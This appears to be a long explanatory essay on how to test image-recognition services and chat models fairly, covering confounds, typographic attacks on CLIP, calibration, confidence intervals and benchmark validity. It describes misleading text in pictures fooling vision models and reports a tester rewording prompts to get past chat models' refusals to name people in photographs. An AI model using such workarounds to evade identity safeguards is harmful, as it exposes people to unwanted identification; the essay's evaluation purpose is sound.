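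*What Inception Net Doesn't See* has a similar case, in which the classifier labeled geese in the sky as warplanes. The sky may have caused the error, or the geese may have looked like aircraft, since both appear as small dark shapes with wings at a distance. Cropping and enlarging the geese would not show which explanation is right, because the crop would still include sky.

To tell the two faults apart, a tester has to change only the background or remove only the object. The table shows the results to expect if just one of the faults makes a service label a distant rocket "airplane".

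| New picture | The rocket was too small | The service has no label "rocket" | The model relied on the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the rocket, enlarged, with sky behind it | "rocket" | no "rocket" | "airplane" |
| Enlarged rocket pasted over a street | "rocket" | no "rocket" | "rocket" |
| Original sky with the rocket erased | no "airplane" | no "airplane" | "airplane" |

Real results are usually less clear, because two faults can occur together. Pasting also creates a problem, since a rocket hanging over a street is odder than the original picture and may have hard edges or the wrong light. For small objects, a new photograph is better. Someone who suspects that a patterned tablecloth made the service mistake a coin for a button can move the coin to a bare table and photograph it from the same distance.

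The surface of an object can also mislead a model. Research cited on Hugging Face's page shows that models trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people do the opposite. This might explain why the Inception classifier had so much trouble with cartoon lions, since a cartoon keeps a lion's outline but not the texture of its fur. Nobody tested this explanation on those pictures, but one way to do so would be to fill the same outlines with fur from a photograph. The upside-down cars are easier to test. Turning the photograph the right way up keeps the car, its size and its surroundings the same, so if the model then recognises the car, its orientation was the problem.

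### A symbol: words, flags and dollar signs

Writing or a familiar symbol in a picture can lead a model to misidentify the object. The best-known example involves CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on pictures paired with text. The training gives a picture and a matching description similar positions in a shared space of numbers. To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of candidate names, and CLIP chooses the one whose position is closest to the picture's. The same training causes the weakness, because a photograph of a bakery sign is likely to have "bakery" in its caption, and a model that learns to read the sign will match more captions. *Dyslexify*, a later paper on the problem, also attributes it to CLIP's reliance on text.

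*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes the resulting errors and calls them typographic attacks. According to The Decoder, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten "iPod" note on it, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. Symbols had a similar effect: CLIP identified a poodle as a piggy bank when several dollar signs were added.

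In another example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5 percent. "Meerkat" got 0.2 percent, behind "weasel", "remote control" and "hamster". All of these names are ImageNet categories, so the candidate labels probably came from that list. If so, part of the error comes from the list. A person would say the picture shows a meerkat with writing over it, but CLIP did not have that option.

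These results are from 2021, but the weakness persists. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) points out that many current chat models use CLIP as their vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test collection called SCAM, on which misleading text cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average. Tests with SCAM also showed that text added by computer has much the same effect as real handwriting, so a tester can use an image editor instead of writing by hand.

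*Dyslexify* (2025) describes a way to find the parts of CLIP that respond to writing and suppress them while the model runs, without retraining it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* applies the same kind of intervention to the encoders of several chat models, and the models then answered more questions correctly about pictures with misleading text. Because the interventions changed only how the models processed the pictures, these results are much stronger evidence than the iPod pictures that reading causes the errors. They don't show that every commercial chat model has the weakness, because an outsider usually can't tell which encoder a service uses.

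A symbol can also skew the description of a whole scene. *The Limitations Of Multimodal Large Language Models*, an undated post by the GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, reports a test in which a chat model was given a photograph of an anti-LGBTQ rally where someone had a Russian flag. GDELT requested six descriptions using three different prompts. All six presented the event as an anti-war protest, usually naming the invasion of Ukraine, although the model had read the words "No Sex" on the signs. The post attributes the error to the flag. Consistent with this explanation, the model did not describe a photograph of another anti-LGBTQ rally, with no recognisable flag, as an anti-war protest. But it wrongly described that rally as a demonstration in favour of same-sex marriage, and the two photographs differed in much more than the flag.

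Blurring the flag in the first photograph would have been a better follow-up. For the apple, the tester can replace the "iPod" note with a blank one of the same size. If the answer is no longer "iPod", the writing caused the error, and if the answer is still wrong, the paper may be hiding too much of the apple. Changing the word to "pizza" is another good check, because an answer that changes to "pizza" as well is hard to explain in any other way. With a counterfactual image, such as a well-known logo with an extra stripe, a model's memory of the usual design can override what the picture shows.

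### A fictional character: memory and refusals

Unlike recognising a coin, naming a character requires knowing who the character is. A person who has never heard of Indiana Jones can describe his hat and whip but cannot name him. A model must also have learned the name during training. If it has not, it can describe the character accurately without naming him, or it can guess.

Chat models may also decline to name a person they can recognize. In 2025 Max Woolf, who had rotated the rabbit-duck drawing six years earlier, asked six chat models to name the notable people in four pictures. Models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named Barack Obama in a photograph of him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 said it couldn't help, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described a person speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop. A tester who counted only correct names would have scored both as failures.

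Woolf then reworded the instructions to get round the refusals. Both models named Obama, and both correctly named Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg in another photograph. The pictures had not changed, so the models must have been able to recognise these people all along. Their refusals came from the way the companies had trained them to behave. For a photograph of Woolf, who is not famous, GPT-4.1 answered that it didn't know. This control shows that the new wording did not simply make the model produce a name for any face.

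Refusals did not always reliably show what a model could do, or even what its policy was. Mistral's model, which had named Obama, responded to Woolf's photograph by saying it could not identify people in images. In the picture of Chan and Zuckerberg, it mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Facebook executive who often appeared in photographs with Zuckerberg. Woolf called Sandberg a guess and said she did not physically resemble Chan. The model may have relied on context, guessing Sandberg because Zuckerberg was in the picture.

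The last picture was a poster for the film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, with four actors in costume. The poster came out in April 2025, after the training data for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ended, so Gemini could not have memorised it. Gemini still named all four actors in the right order. It may have recognised their faces from other pictures, but the studio had announced the cast a year before, so it could also have recognised the film and named the cast from its training data. Meta's model responded that the picture alone was not enough to identify anyone. It then inferred the film from the context and listed people who were mostly from an earlier Fantastic Four film. Alibaba's model correctly named the characters instead of the actors.

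Woolf tried other pictures that he couldn't publish and estimated Gemini's accuracy on public figures at above 90 percent, without giving a count. The four published pictures show that a model can refuse to name someone it is able to identify, but they are too few to rank the models, and they date from 2025. Anthropic's current guide still states that Claude refuses to name people in images, so a test that asks Claude to name a celebrity measures the company's policy. Such a policy need not apply to a drawn character, who isn't a real person. A character from a live-action film is a harder case, since naming the character may amount to naming the actor.

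The tester can then ask the model to describe the same picture before naming the character. If the model describes a blue costume with a "4" on the chest but doesn't name the wearer, it has detected the relevant details and either lacks the name or is withholding it. To tell these apart, the tester can send a drawing of the character, which shows no actor's face, or describe the costume using only words. If the model names the character from the words, it has the name. If it names the character from a whole poster, cropping out the title and the other figures will show whether the answer depended on them.

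A vision model sometimes describes things that aren't in the picture. When GDELT asked its chat model seven times to describe a picture from Russian television, three replies described a tabby cat on a windowsill and another described a field of wheat. When an answer has nothing to do with the picture, it makes sense to send the same picture again before checking anything else, because the fault may not depend on what the picture shows.

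### High scores on odd pictures

Models often don't give low scores to pictures unlike those in their training data, so a threshold misses many of these errors. A model is well calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, and overconfident if its answers are right less often than its scores imply. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about unusual pictures, because most of the pictures in the average are ordinary.

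Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured this effect. They defined the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y)

where P(x | y) is the probability of the input among inputs of class y. The formula takes the class that fits the picture best and asks how unusual the picture would be even there. A standard photograph of a golden retriever has low atypicality because it looks like many other pictures of golden retrievers. An origami hog has high atypicality because it looks unlike the hogs in the training data and unlike everything else in it.

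The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimated them from the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. These numbers form a long list for each picture, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape to each class's training points, then measured how well a new picture fitted the cloud that matched it best. They sorted the test pictures into groups by atypicality and compared the classifier's scores with its accuracy in each group.

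Accuracy fell and calibration got worse as atypicality rose. Even among pictures with similar confidence scores, the model was right less often on the atypical ones. To use invented numbers, a score of 0.9 might mean 90 correct answers in 100 for ordinary photographs and 70 for odd ones. The researchers also proved, for a simple statistical model with two classes, that overconfidence grows with atypicality and that the gap is wider with less training data.

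A low score can also have two meanings. It is appropriate for one of the paper's examples, which fits two ImageNet categories well, hog and comic book. The origami hog also gets a low score, but because it doesn't fit any category well. A toy hog gets a high score even though it is unlike the hogs in the training pictures, and a threshold would not stop that kind of error.

Vendors can partly correct a model's confidence scores. A common method, temperature scaling, adjusts them all with a single number chosen using a set of test pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that typical and atypical inputs need different adjustments, and that accounting for atypicality improved both calibration and accuracy. A single number chosen mostly on ordinary photographs is therefore likely to leave odd pictures with scores that are too high.

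The experiments used research models, not commercial services, and outsiders can't compute atypicality for a service without access to its training data and inner layers. They can make a rougher comparison by collecting ordinary and odd pictures of the same kinds of object, taking the answers that scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and comparing the share that are right in each group. A single wrong answer with a score of 0.93, like the one for the toy hog, can't show that the scores are unreliable, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about 7 in 100 answers with that score.

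## What a few pictures can prove

A single picture can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. If a vendor advertises that its service never mistakes a coin for a button, one photograph of a coin labelled "button" refutes the claim, as long as other people get the same label when they send the same file to the same version of the service. A single success can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Eric Lu announced Ghost Font as a font that only humans could read, and one model disproved this by reading one message.

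Successes need more care than failures, because a model can be right by luck or from memory. Neither the picture nor a close copy should have been in circulation when the company trained the model, which rules out well-known memes. The answer should also be hard to guess, since a model that has to choose between "coin" and "button" will be right about half the time even if the picture is blank.

Most customers need to know how often a service fails rather than whether it can ever fail, and a handful of pictures gives very little information about the failure rate.

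### From six pictures to a failure rate

Suppose a tester submits six photographs of coins and the service gets three wrong. The observed failure rate is 50 percent, but a service with a much lower or higher true rate could easily produce the same result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should contain the true rate in 95 percent of tests.

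The exact version, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out the failure rates that would make the result surprising. At a failure rate of p, the chance of three or more failures in six pictures is

20p³(1 − p)³ + 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

where 20 is the number of ways to choose three pictures out of six, 15 the number of ways to choose four, and so on. This chance is 2.5 percent when p is about 0.12, which is the lower end of the interval. The same calculation for three or fewer failures puts the upper end at about 0.88. Three failures in six are therefore compatible with a service that gets about one coin in eight wrong and with one that gets about one in eight right.

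A service that gets every picture right in a small test can also still have a high failure rate. If it fails on a proportion p of such pictures, its chance of getting ten out of ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.26. MetaMind got all ten pictures right in VentureBeat's 2015 test, but a service that fails on a quarter of such pictures would do that about one time in 18. The table gives exact intervals for several results.

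| Result | Observed failure rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 wrong of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| 30 wrong of 60 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 300 wrong of 600 | 50% | 46% to 54% |
| 0 wrong of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 0 wrong of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |

The limit for ten pictures is 31 percent here because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. Someone who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be can put the whole 5 percent at the upper end, which lowers the limit to 26 percent.

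Many researchers instead use a shortcut, which takes the observed rate r in n pictures and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With no failures in ten, the shortcut gives an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean that the service never fails. With one failure in ten, the interval starts below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the shortcut on simulated results for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. They found that the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which gives 19 to 81 percent for three failures in six, or a Bayesian one, which gives 18 to 82. With six pictures, the exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals are all too wide to be much use,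 so the choice among them matters less than the number of pictures.

Comparing two services takes more pictures still. Suppose one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

pictures for each service. With ten pictures each, the worse service would win about 16 percent of the time and tie another 21 percent. Sending both services the same pictures can reduce the number needed, because neither then gets an easier set by chance, but the saving depends on how often the two fail on the same pictures. The rankings in Bloomberg's test, which changed from picture to picture, are what one would expect from so few pictures, even if some of the services were much better than others.

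All these calculations assume that the tester drew the pictures at random from a larger collection, such as the coin photographs that customers send in. A dealer who wants to test a service on an archive of 20,000 coins can number the files and have a computer pick 200. A tester who picks six odd coins from a drawer can still calculate an interval, but it's unclear what larger set of coins it would describe. If a tester kept only the pictures that failed, no statistical model can make up for that. NIST, the US standards agency, has studied a related problem with language models. For a report announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, it ran 22 models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and used a statistical model to estimate what it calls generalized accuracy, along with the difficulty of each question.

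### The pictures nobody posts

Suppose someone tries 60 pictures, gets six failures and posts only those six. Readers see a service that failed on every picture, but its failure rate across all 60 was 10 percent, with an exact interval of about 4 to 21 percent. The post can be accurate in every detail and still mislead, because it leaves out the 54 pictures the service got right.

Stopping at the first failure has a similar effect. If a service is right 95 percent of the time, a tester will need an average of 20 pictures to find a failure. A report that the first failure came on the twentieth picture would suggest a fairly low failure rate, but without the number of pictures tried, the report shows only that the rate is not zero.

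Selection can happen even if no individual tester is selective. If a thousand people each try one picture on a service that fails 1 percent of the time, about ten of them will get a failure worth posting. If the service failed 5 percent of the time, there would be more posts, but they would look much the same. Nobody knows how many people tried, so readers can't work out the failure rate from the posts.

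Professional researchers choose their material for convenience too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 12 percent took their questions only from convenient sources, and another 27 percent did so in part. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Convenient questions can also be easier than the ones that matter. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators may use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Trick images usually have the opposite bias, because the tester has looked for hard cases.

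### Asking more than once

A chat model may give different answers to the same picture and question, so a test's result depends partly on how many times the tester asks and how the answers are scored. Suppose a model names a particular coin correctly on 70 percent of tries. A tester who asks once has a 30 percent chance of recording a failure. A tester who asks three times and accepts any correct answer will record a success 97 percent of the time, because the chance of three failures in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If the tester instead requires all three answers to be right, the model passes 34 percent of the time (0.7³).

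The lenient way of counting is pass@k. For a single picture with a chance p of a right answer on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k averages this over the pictures. A large k can make a poor model look good. A model that names a coin correctly on one try in ten will do so at least once in ten tries 65 percent of the time. This is a reasonable measure if someone can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, as a coin dealer might. A blind user who asks what is in front of them usually cannot.

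Repeated tries can also show whether failures come from the model's inconsistency or from particular pictures. Two models could each get 70 percent of single tries right on ten pictures. If one has a 70 percent chance of being right on every picture, its expected pass@3 is 97 percent. If the other always gets the same seven pictures right and the same three wrong, its pass@3 is still 70 percent. The three pictures that the second model always gets wrong are worth investigating with follow-up pictures that separate the possible causes.

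Testers can therefore establish that a failure is reproducible by repeating the trial. If a model had a 70 percent chance of naming the coin in a photograph, it would give five wrong answers in a row about once in 400 sets of five. A tester who sees five wrong answers can therefore be fairly confident that the model has real trouble with that photograph, but they reveal little about other coins. When a tester tries six pictures five times each, the sample is six pictures, and counting it as 30 makes the interval much too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem when several questions are about one passage of text. They found that even a standard correction for such clusters gives unreliable intervals when the test is small.

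### What an odd error implies about understanding

A service that labels a coin "button" has got one picture wrong. Many people conclude that it doesn't know what a coin is, but that is a much larger claim, and more pictures of coins would not settle it.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early argument for this kind of conclusion. He considered a program that had correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows where the baby is and how a baby's parts fit together. Brooks argued that the program knew neither, and that a grotesque collage of baby body parts could fool it into answering "baby", whereas a person would see at once what the collage was. If he was right, an odd picture can show that a program lacks knowledge people assumed it had because of its correct label. Brooks did not report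 trying such a collage, and his argument was about the image-labelling programs of 2014.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a more precise argument about text. It argues that a short exam is enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, that nobody with any of the usual misunderstandings would answer entirely correctly. A language model may misunderstand the concept in a way that people don't, in which case it can pass the exam and still misapply the concept.

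To find out how often this happens, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40 percent of the time when producing an example and 40 percent when editing one. They were wrong about 27 percent of the time when judging whether an example was valid, which the researchers report as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means random guessing between two answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

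This argument weakens inferences from a model's failures as well as from its successes. If a child calls a worn coin a button, an adult can guess what the child misunderstood and which other coins will cause trouble, because children's mistakes follow familiar patterns. A model's mistakes may follow different patterns, so a model that fails on this coin might still recognise all the other coins that a child would find equally hard.

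### Firestone's case for matched conditions

The psychologist Chaz Firestone objects to treating a failure as proof of missing knowledge. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), he borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies are clumsy and drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but in experiments they show that they do know, by staring longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

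Firestone therefore asks researchers to match the conditions before comparing people with machines, and suggests three ways to do it. One is to give the machine a human limitation. An adversarial perturbation may be invisible to people only because human eyes lose fine detail that a digital file keeps. Elsayed and colleagues added a simulated retina to their networks, then altered a picture of a cat so that the networks would classify it as a dog. The altered picture began to look like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.

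Researchers can also limit people to a fixed set of labels, as a machine is limited. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the crossword pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but the network has to choose from its list. Zhou and Firestone showed people the pattern and asked them to choose between the network's label and one or more others, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People picked the network's label more often than chance. Much of what made the label seem strange was the restriction to a fixed list, which may also explain the label "cardigan" for Mark Zuckerberg.

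The remaining approach is to give people and networks each a version of the task that suits them. One study found that people's ability to recognize an object drops suddenly when a picture of it is cropped slightly too far, while a network's declines gradually. The researchers had chosen the crops using people. When another group chose them using the network instead, the network's accuracy also dropped suddenly.

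*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) makes a similar case for language models. In one comparison it discusses, people outperformed models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also point out that the same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it has more time to reason. A wrong answer from a chat model in its fastest mode is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do in a slower one.

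To show that a machine's defenders cannot always excuse its failures, Firestone cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. People learn one of these problems from about six examples, but the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight could not explain the gap, because people have blurrier vision and did better. A restricted vocabulary could not explain it either, because people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability. That conclusion covers the kind of network Kim's group trained, and does not automatically apply to the chat models of 2026.

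The harder disagreement is over which difficulties are incidental to a task. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models did badly for unrelated reasons. If a vision service fails to recognise a coin because the image file was shrunk, the difficulty is clearly incidental. Separating the coin from a patterned tablecloth is a less clear case, since picking out an object from its surroundings is arguably part of seeing it. A failure caused by the tablecloth may therefore still count against the service.

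These comparisons also need to treat people fairly, without overstating their abilities. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The way to avoid this is to test some humans. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue that claims about how an algorithm compares with people depend on testing the people as rigorously as the algorithm.

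### People and machines on objects in unusual poses

One experiment shows how much the conditions matter. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues rendered 3D models of 51 everyday objects, such as a cannon and a pair of binoculars, each upright and in 180 random rotations. EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, then labelled the images. For each object, the researchers kept the upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, where there was one, a rotated view that it got wrong. This gave 147 pictures, 51 upright and 96 rotated, all without backgrounds.

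The task was to choose between two names, the right one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise then cut off further processing. Everyone later repeated the task with no time limit. The researchers also tested five other image classifiers and seven models that handle both pictures and text.

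| Who or what chose the name | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

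With no time limit, people took about two seconds per picture and made almost no mistakes. When they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, they scored about the same on rotated objects as the image classifiers did. Whether the classifiers look adequate or poor on rotated objects therefore depends on how long the tester who sets the human baseline looks at each picture.

The matched time limit removed most of the difference in accuracy between people and the classifiers, but evidently not the difference in how they recognised objects. The researchers measured how often two observers were both right or both wrong on the same picture, corrected for chance. If c is the observed share of pictures on which they match and e is the share expected by chance, the measure is κ = (c − e)/(1 − e). Two observers who are each right 70 percent of the time would match on 58 percent of pictures by chance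 (0.7² + 0.3²), so matching on 79 percent gives a κ of 0.5. The classifiers' errors agreed significantly more with one another than with those of people given 40 milliseconds. All the classifiers took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its legs, while most people chose correctly. People had more trouble with a jellyfish whose outline looked like a lampshade.

The choice of pictures also affected the scores. The five classifiers, which did not include EfficientNet, averaged 80 percent on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54 percent on those it had got wrong. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were EfficientNet failures, but the researchers cite earlier work in which EfficientNet failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses. Weighting the two averages to match that figure raises the classifiers' score from 67 percent to about 76. This correction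 is rough, but it shows why the published score is not an estimate of how often such networks fail on randomly turned objects. People still did better than the classifiers, scoring nearly 100 percent on the pictures EfficientNet had got right, while the best classifier scored 82 percent.

The results for chat models are less certain. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8 percent on 96 pictures, which is below chance, but the exact interval runs from about 36 to 56 percent, so it may have been guessing. The researchers also counted any answer outside the two options as wrong. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's score on the 45 hardest pictures from 95 to 91 percent, a difference of about two pictures. Gemini's high score could reflect skill, but the researchers note that the objects were available online and may have been in its training data. These models date from 2024, so their scores do not describe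 the models people use now. The design should still carry over to newer models, with upright views of the same objects as a control and people tested under several time limits.

### Whether the test measures what it claims to

Even a large and fair test can measure the wrong thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks measure abstract qualities indirectly, through tasks that stand in for them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that represents it and a metric that scores performance on the task. For a coin test, the phenomenon might be "recognising coins", the task might be labelling photographs of coins, and the metric might be the share of photographs for which "coin" is the top label.

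Either link can fail. If all the photographs show worn coins on patterned cloth, the task may mostly measure how well a service separates objects from backgrounds. If the metric accepts only "coin", it penalises a service that returns "currency". For some models, Max Woolf's pictures of celebrities tested a policy against naming people rather than the ability to recognise faces. Bean and colleagues advise measuring such side requirements separately. For a coin test, this could mean first checking that the service has a label for coins and can label other objects on the same cloth. Just over half of the benchmarks they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and about a third compared the models with people.

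Comparing results across tests provides a further check. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and benchmarks for different qualities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that this often did not hold. Benchmarks for the same safety quality frequently ranked the models quite differently, and benchmarks for reasoning agreed about as well with benchmarks for knowledge as with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests, so a model may score well on it mainly by reasoning well.

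A tester with access to a dozen services could do the same on a small scale by ranking them on two separate sets of worn coins and on photographs of small print. If the ranking on the first set of coins is closer to the ranking on small print than to the ranking on the second set, the test probably depends on reading the inscription and not on recognising the coin. With only a few pictures in each set, though, chance would affect the rankings too much for such a pattern to show.

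### Old failures and newer models

People also keep citing failures after they are out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, describes this as one form of "underclaiming", or reporting AI systems as less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 experiment that added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered test, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems. In another case, a language model from 2018 did slightly worse than chance on a test of common sense, and a later model of similar design scored 96 percent.

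Bowman also warns about test questions chosen because a model gets them wrong. Anyone can build such a test for any model that ever makes a mistake, and the model will score zero on it, however good it is. Similar models will also score badly. Careful people disagree about some questions, so one could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Absolute scores on such tests therefore do not measure ability, although retesting a model on the same pictures later can show whether particular failures have gone away.

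Bowman considers both hype and underclaiming harmful. Part of the argument against underclaiming is that a company seeing a system work well every day will not believe a critic who insists that it understands nothing, and may then ignore the critic's accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for what later systems will be able to do.

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. For the Bloomberg test, this would mean adding to the "cardigan" headline that the services date from early 2015 and that multimodal chat models have since surpassed them. Some old failures persist, however. Misleading text in a picture fooled OpenAI's CLIP model in 2021 and was still lowering the scores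 of vision-language models in 2026. The only way to tell whether an old picture still causes a failure is to run it through a current model.

### What to record

Other people can repeat a test or judge its result only if the tester recorded its details. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". The record of an informal test of a vision service needs at least seven items. The examples in the table are invented.

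| Record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, called through the API | A newer or smaller model may answer differently |
| Date | December 4, 2026 | The service may drift even if its name stays the same |
| Settings | Default image detail, code execution off | They affect how much of the picture the model receives and whether it can zoom in |
| Prompt | "What is the small round object on the cloth?" | Other wording may change the answer |
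| Original file | The 4,000-pixel photograph, not a screenshot | Resizing and compression can remove the detail that mattered |
| All attempts | 60 pictures, three tries each, with every answer | Without the successes, nobody can calculate a rate |
| Expected answer, fixed beforehand | "Coin" or "euro"; "metal" counts as wrong | A tester who has seen the answer may grade it more harshly or more kindly |

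For a labelling service, the settings should include the threshold and the maximum number of labels, and the answers should include the scores.

A plain spreadsheet is enough for publishing every answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks benchmark makers to publish every answer too, arguing that overall scores alone make it hard to work out what drives a model's performance. The complete output of Mariya Yao's chihuahua and muffin test was online, so a reader could recount the muffins and correct the published total.

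Before submitting the photograph of the coin, the tester should write down which answers will count as right. This takes little effort, and the expected answer is the hardest part of the test to reconstruct later. Ideally, the tester should also show the photograph to a few people who have not seen the coin. If half of them say "button", the picture is a poor test of whether a machine can recognise a coin.

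## Systematic tests of commercial labelling services

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers tested commercial labelling services on hundreds or thousands of pictures and counted the errors under a stated rule. Chance affects these counts much less than it affects a test with six pictures, but the results can still depend more on which answers count as right than on which service is tested. Vendors have since updated their models, so most of these results are out of date.

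### Odd cats, giraffes and faces

For *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) collected 8,060 pictures in 36 categories, deliberately favouring odd ones. Most came from web searches and some from image generators such as Midjourney. The collection includes drawings, cartoons and clip art as well as photographs, and its "person" category includes figures made of wire, clay and matches. Borji included some easy pictures and did not select pictures on the basis that a particular model had failed on them, so the collection is less skewed towards difficult pictures than a set of known failures.

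Borji used six everyday categories, including cats, giraffes and faces, to test commercial services. For the animals, the test used Microsoft's object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and names it. The paper gives the number of pictures for each name, so a reader can score the same answers more or less strictly:

| Answers that count as right | Cats (407 pictures) | Giraffes (138 pictures) |
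|---|---|---|
| "Cat" or "giraffe" only | 95 (23%) | 30 (22%) |
| Also "Persian cat" | 104 (26%) | 30 (22%) |
| Also "animal" | 130 (32%) | 45 (33%) |
| Also "mammal" | 225 (55%) | 91 (66%) |

Borji's headline figures, 54.8 percent for cats and 65.9 percent for giraffes, use the most lenient rule. (The listed cat answers add up to 55.3 percent, a difference of two pictures.) The detector did clearly better on giraffes under that rule, but about equally well on both animals under the strictest one. Both rules are reasonable, depending on how the labels will be used. The label "mammal" doesn't help someone searching a photo library for cats, but it is good enough for a program that only has to separate animals from furniture.

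The paper's paragraph on cows repeats the one on cats word for word, including the number of pictures, so it gives no usable result for cows. The detector found 25.8 percent of the 539 cars. It found 27.4 percent of the 1,217 people, even though "snowman", "doll" and "sculpture" also counted as correct labels for them.

For the 289 pictures of faces, a detector scored a hit if the area shared by its box and the box marking a face was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. Microsoft's face service succeeded on 45.3 percent of the pictures and Face++, from the Chinese company MEGVII, on 23.9 percent. Google's MediaPipe, a software library rather than a labelling service, reached 50.5 percent. Borji regarded even these figures as overestimates because the rule was relaxed.

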